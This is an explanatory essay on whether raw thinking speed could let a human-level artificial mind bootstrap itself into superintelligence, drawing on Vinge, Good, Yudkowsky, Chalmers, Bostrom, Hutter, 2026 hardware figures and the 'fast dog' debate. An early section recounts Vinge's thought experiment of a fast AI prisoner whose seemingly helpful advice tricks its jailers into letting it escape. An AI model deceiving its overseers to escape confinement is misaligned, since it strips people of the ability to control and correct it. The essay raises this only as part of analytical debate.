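# Would speed alone let a fast artificial mind make itself superintelligent?

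## What is the argument from speed to superintelligence?

A superintelligence is a mind that far outperforms the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work. The argument from speed is one of the simplest proposals for how one might come about. It starts with an artificial mind that is no cleverer than a person but runs much faster than a brain, perhaps thousands or millions of times faster. Such a mind could fit centuries of thinking into a few weeks. If it spent those centuries on artificial intelligence (AI) research, the reasoning goes, it would find out how to build a mind cleverer than itself, or how to rebuild itself as one.

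The usual example of such a mind is an emulation, or upload: a brain copied in enough detail to run as a computer program that behaves as the original would. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argues briefly that emulations are possible. The brain is a machine, in that its parts obey physical laws. People will eventually be able to simulate that machine closely, and a close enough simulation would act as intelligently as the original. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone here, so his argument does not depend on whether an emulation would be conscious. The argument from speed does not require emulations, since any AI system as able as a human researcher would do. Emulations are a convenient example because a sped-up emulation has the same abilities as the original person and differs only in speed.

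The speed-up factor is how many times faster a mind runs than its biological original or a person doing the same work. Subjective time is time measured by the amount of thinking done. At a speed-up of a thousand, a subjective century takes about five weeks. At a million, a subjective year takes about 32 seconds and a century takes less than an hour. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that minds running a million times as fast as ours would fit as much subjective time as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing into about 21 hours. Such a mind would wait almost two subjective years for a person who takes one minute to answer a question.

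### Fast minds and clever minds

In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. He called a human-equivalent mind run fast "weak superhumanity". He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. Over some years of subjective time, the prisoner could surely come up with advice that looked helpful to the jailers and happened to lead to an escape. Vinge guessed that a mind like this would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at that speed is tens of thousands of subjective years. He called a mind better in kind "strong superhumanity", and held that it would take more than a higher clock speed. He suggested that a dog's mind run very fast might never arrive at a human insight.

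The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, a speed superintelligence can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as people do work that no other animal can. Bostrom adds collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller intellects working together, as in a company or an academic field.

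A fast mind and a large group of ordinary ones can both do a great deal of thinking in a day, but they differ on serial work, where each step depends on the one before. Parallel work splits into pieces that many workers can do at once. The reading guide gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. A fast mind can also do parallel work by taking the pieces in turn, but a group can't speed up serial work by adding people. This suggests that a fast mind should do at least as well as a group with the same total output of thought. The guide mentions one possible exception, that a group brings a variety of knowledge and approaches, but partly retracts it because a single fast system could try different approaches at different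 times.

Whether speed is itself a kind of intelligence is partly a matter of definition. Chalmers stipulates that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence. This is a fair way to test the argument. If a mind a million times faster already counted as superintelligent, the argument's conclusion would be true by definition, and there would be no need to show that the mind could redesign anything.

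Still, speed and quality are hard to separate in practice. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) considers an agent acting in an environment. If both speed up by the same factor, nothing changes between them, and the inhabitants of a uniformly accelerated virtual world would not notice the acceleration. If only the agent speeds up, the world seems to it to slow down. It has more time to reflect on each observation but receives fewer observations per hour of thought, so its decisions become better reasoned but less well informed. Hutter expects the net effect to be better decisions, up to some limit on how much anyone can extract from a limited amount of information. He also points out that many AI search methods return better answers the longer they run, though on realistic learning problems they tend to level off short of the best answer. An observer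 who judged a fast mind by what it achieved in a day might well call it more intelligent, and would not be obviously wrong. The question is whether such a mind could then reach quality superintelligence or, in Vinge's terms, get from weak to strong superhumanity.

### Good, Solomonoff and the two explosions

The idea that machines might improve machines in a runaway fashion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could do better again. Good called this run of improvements, which would end far above human ability, an intelligence explosion. He thought people would more likely than not build the first ultraintelligent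 machine before 2000.

Good starts with a machine that is already cleverer than everyone. He assumes that people will build it but doesn't explain how. Chalmers breaks the path to such machines and beyond into steps. He uses AI for a machine of human level, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His three premises are that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Good's reasoning supports the third premise. The argument from speed is meant to support the second, by getting from human level to above human level using only time.

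A speed explosion is a different process. Faster machines build still faster ones, with no claim that they are cleverer. Chalmers credits the idea to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of inductive inference. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supposed that engineers had built a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability and asked what would follow if society kept buying more of them to do computer science. Let *c* be the size of the computer-science community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then

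$$\frac{dc}{dt} = R\,x \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = A\,c$$

Money buys researchers at the going price, and the more researchers there are, the faster the price of computing falls. Solomonoff assumed that a purely human community halves the cost of computing every four years, which sets *A* at about 0.17. Combining the equations gives

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A\,(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R$$

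Because the growth rate depends on the square of the quantity that is growing, the quantity outruns any exponential curve and becomes infinite at a finite date. If a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the entire human community (*R* = 1), that date arrives after about four and a half years. At a tenth of the spending it arrives after about eleven years, and at a hundredth after about twenty-one. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped applying, and he claimed only that the community would become at least a hundred times larger within the eleven years.

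In this model, though, the number of researchers a dollar will buy grows explosively, but no single mind thinks any faster. Chalmers notes that Solomonoff was also describing what might be called a population explosion, which seems the better name for what the equations describe. Solomonoff reconsidered in an afterword, suggesting that multiplying one machine's capacity by *n* should raise its scientific output by much more than a factor of *n*, because the parts of a single machine can share all their information, while separate scientists have to communicate by talking.

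### Two years, one year, six months

The version that does speed up individual minds comes from *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay Yudkowsky published online in 1996. In the core passage, which Hutter quotes, Yudkowsky starts with the observation that computing speed doubles every two years. He then restates this as every two years *of work*, and finally as every two *subjective* years of work. The three statements are equivalent as long as the researchers are people. But if the researchers are programs running on the computers they improve, the third statement implies that each doubling takes half as much calendar time as the one before.

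Suppose AI researchers reach human level and human speed today. They need two years to double the speed of computers. They then move to the new computers and run twice as fast, so the next two subjective years of research take one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next three months, and so on. The total is

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

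because each term covers exactly half of the distance that remains to 4. However many doublings there are, all of them fit inside four years.

| Doubling | Researchers' speed during it | Calendar time it takes | Time elapsed at its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1× | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2× | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3rd | 4× | 6 months | 3 years 6 months |
| 4th | 8× | 3 months | 3 years 9 months |
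| 10th | 512× | about 34 hours | 4 years less 34 hours |
| 20th | about 524,000× | about 2 minutes | 4 years less 2 minutes |

Twenty doublings multiply speed by about a million and take the researchers only forty subjective years, roughly one career. For most of the four calendar years, very little seems to happen. The four-year total depends on the assumptions. With a doubling time of eighteen months, it falls to three years. With two-year doublings, the total would be about 2.9 years if the researchers moved onto faster chips continuously instead of waiting for each doubling to finish. Chalmers notes that physics forbids infinite speed, but replies that present hardware may be very far from the physical limit.

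The argument depends mainly on switching from calendar years to subjective years. Yudkowsky still defended a loose form of this step in 2013, when he described an exchange with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had drawn a graph in which computing power per dollar kept growing at the same pace after a cheap computer matched one brain, and even until it matched a billion. Yudkowsky asked why the pace should stay the same with minds like that doing the research. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this had cause and effect backwards. In his view, chips improve because engineers think about them, and the number of calendar years that pass is irrelevant. Faster engineers ought therefore to speed up the trend, even if nobody can say by how much.

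That seems right about the direction, but the figure of four years requires two more assumptions. Each doubling must take the same two years of research as the one before, although discoveries may get harder to find. Those two years must also consist entirely of thinking, because if building each new generation of chips took any fixed amount of time, the sum would not converge.

Even if we grant the whole series, it ends with the same minds it began with, running faster. Chalmers therefore treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, since either could happen without the other. He then combines them. Suppose a machine can, in two subjective years, produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, and each successor can do the same. After twenty generations the machines run a million times faster and, if intelligence can be measured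 on such a scale, are nearly seven times as intelligent. Both speed and intelligence exceed every finite level before four objective years have passed. The speedup explains why this happens so soon, but the extra intelligence comes from the 10 percent gain per generation, which Chalmers assumes. Someone arguing from speed alone cannot assume that gain and must show that the additional thinking time would produce it.

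### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom offers a reason to think that speed alone could let a fast mind make itself superintelligent. *Superintelligence 5* explains that he distinguishes between the direct and indirect reach of a form of superintelligence. Direct reach covers the tasks that a system can carry out itself, and it differs between forms. A collective superintelligence is good at work that splits into parts, and a quality superintelligence can do things that a merely fast mind cannot. Indirect reach covers what a system can bring about by first creating another system. Bostrom claims that each form could in time create the others, so their indirect reach is the same. For example, a speed superintelligence might be unable to grasp some piece of mathematics however long it tried, yet still design a quality superintelligence that grasped it at once.

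This compact version of the argument from speed depends heavily on the words "in time". Suppose that a person who never aged or lost interest would need ten thousand years to work out how to build a cleverer mind. A similar mind running a million times faster would need less than four days. If the person would need a billion years, the fast mind would need a thousand, and would progress too slowly for an intelligence explosion to take anyone by surprise. If the person would never manage it, because the design depends on ideas that no human-level mind can form, then no speed-up would be enough.

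The claim about indirect reach also applies to the other forms of superintelligence. A quality superintelligence could presumably design faster hardware for itself, and a well-organised crowd of ordinary minds could in principle build either of the other forms. Human science, taken as a collective intelligence, is already attempting something similar. So equal indirect reach does not make speed special as a route to superintelligence. A fast mind's advantage over a research community of ordinary speed would be that it finishes sooner, provided that it can do the work at all.

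### The argument in six premises

No single text sets the argument from speed out in full. Assembled from the pieces above, it runs:

1. A mind of human level can run very fast, thousands or millions of times faster than a biological brain.
2. Extra thinking time yields better results, and not merely the same results sooner.
3. Redesigning itself, or designing a cleverer successor, lies within the ability of a human-level mind that has enough time.
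4. One such mind can learn all the fields that the redesign requires.
5. Little of the work has to wait on the outside world.
6. The gains compound: each improvement makes the next one come more easily or more quickly, and the run continues until it is far above human level.

Therefore, a mind no smarter than a person would turn itself into a quality superintelligence in little calendar time if it ran fast enough.

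Premises 1 and 5 determine when the mind would become superintelligent. If the true speed-up is a thousand and not a million, or if half of the work consists of waiting for laboratories, the mind may still become superintelligent, but later. Premises 2, 3 and 4 determine whether it would ever do so, so a failure in any of them is much more serious. Premise 6 determines how far the improvement goes. Without it, a fast mind might make one real improvement and then stall, somewhat above the best human but by far less than a human is above a mouse.

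History gives premise 2 some support. Yudkowsky attributes the difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first to time. People could not invent the transistor until somebody had discovered electricity and told them about it. Long chains of discovery like this have to happen in sequence, however many people work on them. A mind that lived through a thousand subjective years in a morning would have time for chains of that length. However, the comparison is generous to the fast mind, because those thousand years of progress came from a civilisation of many millions of people, with new minds in every generation and a whole planet to experiment on, while the argument concerns one mind in a computer. Running many specialised copies would make premise 4 easier to defend, but the argument would then depend on collective superintelligence as well as speed.

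### Who has relied on speed

Yudkowsky's 1996 essay comes closest to an argument from speed alone, but he was the first to back away from it. Two years later the economist Robin Hanson challenged its doubling series on a mailing list. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, replied that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible course of events. He saw no justification for extending a fixed doubling time forever, or for assuming that AI systems would have exactly human abilities. Above all, the series left out several things he expected to matter, including increases in intelligence as opposed to speed. He called it a least-case argument, meaning that even on the least dramatic assumptions, with no mind becoming more intelligent, progress would stop following the human timetable.

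By 2013 Yudkowsky had dropped the hardware version of the argument. He no longer expected faster chips to play much part in an intelligence explosion, because he thought an AI system in a hurry would spread onto existing computers rather than wait years for a new chip factory. More important, he expected better algorithms to yield much more than faster hardware. His favourite evidence was computer chess, where the program Deep Rybka 3 had reached a rating some 500 points above that of Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, on less than a quarter of the computing power. He also observed that serial processor speeds, which must keep rising for the doubling series to work, had nearly stopped doing so around 2004. He said that "sped-up humans would not constitute superintelligences." He ranked quality of design as the best way to improve a mind, followed by size and speed, and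 then quantity, and he noted that humans dominate the planet without having the fastest neurons. He kept the doubling series only as a teaching example, because people find faster minds easier to imagine than smarter ones.

The other writers treat speed as one advantage among several, or use it for some other purpose. Vinge used a fast mind to argue that confinement would fail. He thought the best guesses about the future would come from considering strong superhumanity, which he did not derive from speed. Chalmers pairs speed with separate gains in intelligence. Bostrom lists fast components (about ten million times faster than neurons) alongside many other advantages of digital minds, including larger size, better memory, software that engineers can edit, and the ability to copy themselves and share what they have learned. But his claim about indirect reach does imply that a speed superintelligence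 could eventually achieve quality superintelligence, which is the closest any later writer comes to holding that speed is enough.

Hutter is the most doubtful of them. He imagines a society of emulated people on a fixed stock of computing power, free to invent, argue and improve its own algorithms, and finds an intelligence explosion there implausible. Yudkowsky expects nearly the opposite, that the explosion would begin with better algorithms on existing machines. Both agree that a speed explosion would not by itself be an intelligence explosion, but they disagree about how much a mind could gain by redesigning itself on the hardware it already has. Their disagreement concerns premises 3 and 6, on which the doubling of computer speeds has no bearing.

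## How fast could an artificial mind run?

The million-fold speed-up in the argument's first premise comes from comparing the parts of a brain with the parts of a computer. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor goes through two to four billion clock cycles, roughly ten million times as many. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, and light, which sets the limit for signals in a computer, is 2.5 million times faster. The essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* mentions that transistors switch about 25 million times faster than neurons. If the speed of components were all that mattered, a million would be a cautious estimate.

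Yudkowsky draws the same contrast by counting serial steps, which happen one after another. If neurons fire about a hundred times a second, anything a person does in one second takes at most a hundred such steps. Neuroscientists call this the hundred-step rule. He estimates that a single processor of 2013 could run about 10<sup>14</sup> steps in a day. A conversation that had gone on without a break for the past 150,000 years, with one statement every five seconds, would contain only about 10<sup>12</sup> statements.

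### Why fast parts do not make a fast mind

A brain takes few steps in a row, but it does an enormous amount at each one. Yudkowsky roughly estimates 100 billion neurons with a thousand synapses each, active about a hundred times a second, which comes to 10<sup>16</sup> synaptic events a second. If a processor core performed a billion simple operations a second and needed only one for each event, it would take ten million seconds, or nearly four months, to get through one second of brain activity. It would be this slow even though it is ten million times faster than a single neuron. Millions of cores working together could match a brain, but they would have to exchange results constantly.

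The count is uncertain. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, assumed that an emulation would need 10<sup>15</sup> instructions a second, a tenth of the figure above, to run as fast as a human brain. If an accurate emulation had to include the chemistry inside each cell, it might need far more.

Distance also reduces the advantage. A signal at 120 metres a second crosses a brain 15 centimetres wide in a little over a thousandth of a second, while light crosses a data centre 300 metres wide in a millionth of a second. Light travels millions of times faster than the nerve signal, but the data centre is so much wider than the brain that the crossing is only about a thousand times quicker. An emulation running a million times faster than life would have to update its neurons every ten billionths of a second or so, and light covers only three metres in that time. By Yudkowsky's count, the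 same emulation would need 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second, which would take roughly a million of today's best AI chips. Nobody could fit and cool that many chips in a space three metres across.

Heat is already the main reason processors stay at two to four billion cycles a second. With powerful cooling, an ordinary processor could run at more than five billion, according to *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber*. One writer has argued that data centres full of uploads would end up in the deep sea because they would need so much cooling. Hanson imagined an upload with a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall, which would move and think about 260 times as fast as we do. Its brain would use about 16 watts, even with molecular-scale computers that don't yet exist. It would glow in air, or might live underwater to keep cool.

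### One token at a time

Large language models are the artificial systems closest to a human researcher, and their speed is easier to measure. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*, a Czech report on a new Amazon chip, divides the work into two phases. In the first, the model processes the whole prompt and builds a working memory of it. It can process many tokens at once, so its speed is limited mostly by how much arithmetic the chip can do. In the second, the model generates its answer serially, one token at a time, because each token depends on all the earlier ones.

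For every new token, the chip has to load the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, from memory. Pragya reports in *Amazon launches Ergo open-weight AI model and Trainium3SR chip* that Amazon's model Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses about 55 billion of them for any one token. At one byte each, that is 55 gigabytes per token. A leading AI chip of 2025 could read about 8,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, so on its own it could produce at most about 145 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic. Spreading the model over several chips adds memory bandwidth, but then the chips have to spend time communicating.

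Specialised hardware gets around this by keeping the weights on the chip. The chip company Cerebras builds processors the size of a silicon wafer, each with 44 gigabytes of fast memory. According to Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026), the weights stay in place while tokens flow through the model's layers from one wafer to the next. Amazon's new system works on a similar principle. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026) puts a complete system's memory bandwidth at 41 million gigabytes a second, enough in principle to read Ergo's 55 gigabytes in just over a millionth of a second. But Amazon reports a top speed of 2,200 tokens a second, which means each token takes about 340 times as long as that. Most of that time presumably goes on passing results through the layers in order, with only a small part of the machine working on a given token at any moment.

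A diffusion model starts with a block of placeholder tokens and fills in many of them at each pass, instead of generating strictly one token at a time. In 2025 the software developer Simon Willison recorded Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion at 857 tokens a second. Google compared the model's quality with that of one of its cheapest models.

### Speed costs more than copies

Once a chip has loaded a model's weights, it can use them for many conversations at once, so running a hundred copies of the model costs much less than a hundred times as much as running one. Hart (2026), in *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar*, reports that a single AMD chip produced a total of 21,333 tokens a second on the model DeepSeek-R1. The test gives the chip all its questions in advance and sets no deadline for any single answer. That output would supply about three hundred conversations at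 70 tokens a second each, but it doesn't mean the chip could write one answer at 21,333 tokens a second.

Prices reflect this. Willison notes that in February 2026 Anthropic offered its model Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.5 times the normal speed for six times the normal price. The same money would buy six copies at normal speed, which together would produce 2.4 times as much text as the fast one. OpenAI's *Speed*, a documentation page for its coding tool Codex, lists a 1.5-fold speed-up for 2 to 2.5 times the usual credits, depending on the model. But in 2025 the Chinese lab Moonshot set the regular price of a fourfold speed-up at only four times the normal rate. Prices also depend on competition and on how much spare hardware a company has, so they are only a rough guide to costs.

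Anyone with a fixed budget must therefore choose between a few fast minds and many slow ones. Many slow copies are the better buy if the work can be divided, and speed is worth the extra cost only when the steps must be done in order or someone is waiting. Hanson expected uploads to face a similar choice. At first, most of their colleagues would be ordinary people and most physical processes would suit human speeds, so running much faster might not repay the cost of the hardware. He thought speed would be more worthwhile once whole communities of uploads ran at the same faster speed.

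Recent hardware has mostly increased how many copies of an AI can run at once. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the same quarter of 2026. The chips' combined peak arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold over the same period. Epoch's index measures how many requests the chips could serve at once, so it gives little information about how fast any single agent thinks.

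### Speeds in 2026

In September 2026 the two leading models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, puts both at between 56 and 69 tokens a second, depending on how much effort the user asks for. The firm's comparison of Astra with another model puts Astra at 52, so the figure varies between measurements. The wait before Astra starts its answer varies far more, from about two seconds at its lowest effort setting to 265 at its highest, presumably because at the highest setting it first writes a long chain of reasoning that the user doesn't see.

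Special hardware is much faster. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Previewing Ultrafast mode* that GPT-5.6 Sol could produce up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras chips, as much as 14 times its standard speed. In December, Amazon reported more than 400 tokens a second for Ergo on its ordinary chips and up to 2,200 on the new system. The most extreme case is a chip from the start-up Taalas with a single model built into the hardware. Willison reports that it runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, at 17,000 tokens a second.

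People speak at about 150 words a minute and read silently at about 240. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, which gives these comparisons:

| System | Tokens a second | Compared with speech | Compared with silent reading | Time to write what a person could say in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | 66 | 20× | 12× | 5 years |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | up to 750 | 225× | 140× | 5 months |
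| Ergo, new Amazon system | up to 2,200 | 660× | 410× | 8 weeks |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Taalas chip | 17,000 | 5,100× | 3,200× | 1 week |

The comparison with speech would give a speed-up factor only if a model and a person needed the same number of words to do the same thinking. A person does much of their thinking without words, and may see at a glance what a model needs a page of reasoning to work out. Models also differ in how many tokens they need. In its coding tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer tokens than any other agent, so it could finish sooner than a rival that writes just as quickly. The comparison with reading understates a model's speed, because it sets a person's reading against a model's writing. A model takes in its prompt many tokens at a time and can get through a long document in seconds.

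The time taken to finish a whole task is more informative. Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of professional tasks, such as legal briefs and engineering reports, and Ultrafast mode finished them 5.6 times faster than the standard service. If the model really wrote 14 times faster throughout, about a ninth of the original time must have gone on things that faster writing doesn't shorten. A model can also finish a task sooner without writing faster. In simulations by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on a set of computer tasks, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored higher. The two models write at roughly the same rate, so most of the time saved must have come from taking fewer or better steps.

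These tests compare models with each other. For a comparison with people, Computertrends describes a chip-design project at Amazon in which teams of AI agents took about a week to finish work that had taken engineers months, perhaps a tenfold speed-up. But the agents ran hundreds of experiments at once, so the figure reflects the number of agents as well as the speed of each one.

### Emulated brains

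Language models are not emulations, so we can't infer from their speeds how fast a copied brain would run. Work on animal brains is a better guide, though it is at an early stage. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. The volunteer project OpenWorm has since built a simulated worm body that crawls, but it doesn't reproduce the animal's full range of behaviour, and the project's detailed body simulation runs far slower than real time. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they affect each other or how those effects change with experience.

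In 2024 scientists finished a wiring diagram of the adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simple simulation, in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. When they stimulated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the ones that extend the fly's mouthparts, and laboratory experiments confirmed most of the predictions they tested. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body, which walked, groomed and fed, but ready-made controllers supplied the details of the leg movements, so not all of the behaviour came from the copied brain. A modern computer can easily run a network this simple, and fly emulation is held back instead by missing knowledge about the fly.

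Computing power becomes a serious limit with the mouse. In 2025 a Japanese and American team simulated about nine million neurons, roughly a whole mouse cortex, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Each second of simulated activity took up to 32 seconds to compute. The team filled in the wiring from statistics, not from the brain of any one mouse, and did not try to reproduce a mouse's behaviour. A human brain has nearly ten thousand times as many neurons. If the computing power needed grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating a human brain in the same detail in real time would take about 300,000 times as much as Fugaku has. Simpler models of neurons would need much less, but nobody yet knows how much detail an emulation can leave out and still act like the original.

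### The first such mind might be slow

These numbers are relevant to an objection Yudkowsky had heard mainly from friends, that the first AI system to reach human level might already be using a large share of all available computing power. It could then be slower than a person and hard to speed up until better chips arrive. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber* makes a similar point about brain emulations. If people create the first emulations as soon as any machine can run one, they will run much slower than a biological brain. But if computers become powerful enough long before anyone can scan a brain in enough detail, the first emulations could be fast.

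In 2013 Yudkowsky found the objection hard to assess because he expected progress to come mainly from better algorithms, but he could not rule it out. He replied that a slow AI would not be slow at everything, since it should at least do arithmetic faster than a person, and that its makers were unlikely to persist with one too slow to work with. He also argued that a system with poor algorithms and a lot of hardware has the most to gain from better algorithms. Someone who deliberately built a slow AI to gain time to react might only have given it more hardware to use once its software improved. He expected a human-designed AI to take many more sequential steps than it needed to, so better algorithms could make it much faster, perhaps all at once. He said he was generally uncertain about the point.

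So far, language models have differed from the system in the objection. Training the most capable ones takes huge amounts of computing power, but running a single copy takes only a small fraction of it, and companies serve very large numbers of users at once. If the first model able to do all of a human researcher's work is like them, its owners could run many copies from the day they finish it. Making one copy think much faster would be harder, because the model has to produce its tokens in order and extra chips help only up to a point. A system that reached human level only by using enormous computing power on every answer would be closer to the one in the objection.

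### From a few hundred to a million

The evidence from 2026 supports the view that an artificial mind could do a researcher's work between ten and a few hundred times as fast as a person. The low end is consistent with the ordinary speed of the leading models and with Amazon's chip-design project. The high end requires special hardware and assumes, generously, that a model does as much thinking per word as a person does.

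A factor of a thousand is a modest extrapolation, since Ergo already writes 660 times faster than people speak, though it is weaker than the best models. But larger models have barely sped up in the past two years. Willison saw Cerebras hardware run a 70-billion-parameter model at 2,000 tokens a second in October 2024, and Ergo, which uses 55 billion parameters for each token, is only slightly faster, although models that run at this speed have become far more capable. Small models have sped up more. The Taalas chip now achieves about ten times the 1,800 or so tokens a second at which Cerebras ran Llama 3.1 8B in 2024.

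On a three-gigahertz chip, a large model that produces one token at a time could not write a million times faster than people speak. That speed would require 3.3 million tokens a second, or one every 0.3 millionths of a second. Large models have around a hundred layers, which must run in order, so each layer would get three billionths of a second, or about nine ticks of the chip's clock. Each layer requires several large multiplications, done one after another, and each multiplication involves adding up thousands of numbers. Adding 8,000 numbers in pairs takes 13 rounds, so at one tick per round, even one multiplication would take longer than the time available for the whole layer. If we allow five multiplications per layer and no time for signals to travel, the limit is about 140,000 times the speed of speech. Models with fewer layers could exceed this, as could methods that produce many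 tokens in one pass, but no existing system comes near that limit.

A mind running a million times faster than a human one would get through the centuries from Socrates to Turing, Yudkowsky's example, in 21 hours. At 200 times human speed, which is about what the fastest hardware now offers for a model close to the best, it would take twelve years.

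## What would a dog's mind achieve if it ran a million times faster?

A dog's mind running a million times faster would live through a thousand subjective years in under nine hours. Vinge asked in 1993 whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He didn't answer outright, but he clearly expected not. He added that we might see something different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

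The dog is a useful test because we know roughly what an ordinary dog can do. If the sped-up dog had a human insight after nine hours, the extra time must have produced it. With a sped-up person, it would be harder to tell what came from the extra time and what came from abilities the person already had.

The dog also needs a simulated world that runs as fast as it does. Otherwise, a ball that spends two seconds in the air would seem to the dog to take more than three weeks to come down. In such a world, the dog lives a thousand years of a dog's life, so the question is what a dog that never aged would achieve in that time.

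### The dog that remains a dog

In 1997 Bostrom asked an email list whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough, and whether a dog's brain would. The computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, replied that an uploaded dog would remain a dog even if it lived for millennia. He distinguished between qualitative intelligence, the ability to find good solutions to problems, and quantitative intelligence, the ability to solve many problems in a given period. In his view, speeding up a mind increases only its quantitative intelligence. (Bostrom had also imagined dogs trained to act as the parts of a computer, but Sandberg thought the intelligence there would not be the dogs'.)

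Sandberg's distinction works better for dogs than for people. A mathematician who can't prove a theorem in an afternoon may prove it in seven years, so extra time lets some minds solve harder problems, not just more problems of the same difficulty. Supposedly, it wouldn't do this for a dog.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh used the example to argue against the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence. He wrote that a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess, and he quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had said in 2008 that sheer processing power is not "pixie dust". Walsh expected machines to surpass people eventually, but he thought people might have to program much of that ability themselves.

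In a later book, *2062: The World That AI Made*, which Scroll.in excerpted, Walsh argues that a dog could not talk or compose a sonnet, however fast it thought, because it has no complex language. It would think about squirrels and sticks more quickly, but probably not much more deeply. Walsh adds that intelligence takes years of experience, in which people train their intuitions and learn to apply old ideas to new situations.

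The point about experience doesn't help him much, because a fast mind in an equally fast world would have plenty of it. Chess is also an awkward example, because Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining about 200 million positions a second, although in most other ways it was far less capable than a dog. Its engineers had given it the rules of chess and a method for finding good moves, so extra speed made it play better. A dog has no such method, and running its mind faster would not give it one.

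### Replies to the fast dog

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy partly agrees with Walsh. He had earlier argued that faster hardware improves a system's performance without making it any better at improving itself. But in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a point-by-point response to Walsh, he denies that anyone knows the fast dog would fail.

He points out that people have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic. Teachers have also used different methods and more time to train people with severe learning disabilities to do complex things that others had thought were beyond them. With thousands of years of training, he suggests, a dog might learn to play a decent game of chess. This changes Vinge's question, which was about a dog living its own life. A trainer who breaks chess down into steps a dog can learn has done much of the thinking for it. Still, how far animals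 get with more training is a factual question, and there is some evidence on it.

Yampolskiy anticipates the objection that language depends on brain structures dogs largely lack, so a dog would need millions of years of evolution rather than thousands of years of training. He replies that brains are very adaptable, and that some people missing most of their brain have nearly normal abilities. His example is a French civil servant, described in *The Lancet* in 2007, who had a job, a family and an IQ of 75 although fluid had filled much of his skull. The case shows that a human brain can develop in a very unusual shape and still work, but not that a dog's brain could develop human abilities. A dog's cortex has about half a billion neurons, compared with a human's sixteen billion, and none of the millions of dogs that have grown up hearing people talk has learned to hold a conversation.

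He also notes that most intelligence tests are timed, so a faster mind would score higher. Extra speed would help a person who runs out of time, but only on questions they would eventually get right. It would not help a dog that can't understand the questions.

Yampolskiy's analogy with computers has a similar problem. An Intel 286, a processor from the 1980s, is too slow to recognise live speech. A fast enough version could do it, but only because programmers have written speech-recognition software for it to run. Nobody has written equivalent software for a dog's mind, and the argument from speed requires the fast mind to write its own.

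His best point is that nobody has done the experiment, so the argument is speculation until someone can run an accurate digital dog. Scientists still can't emulate even a fly's full behaviour.

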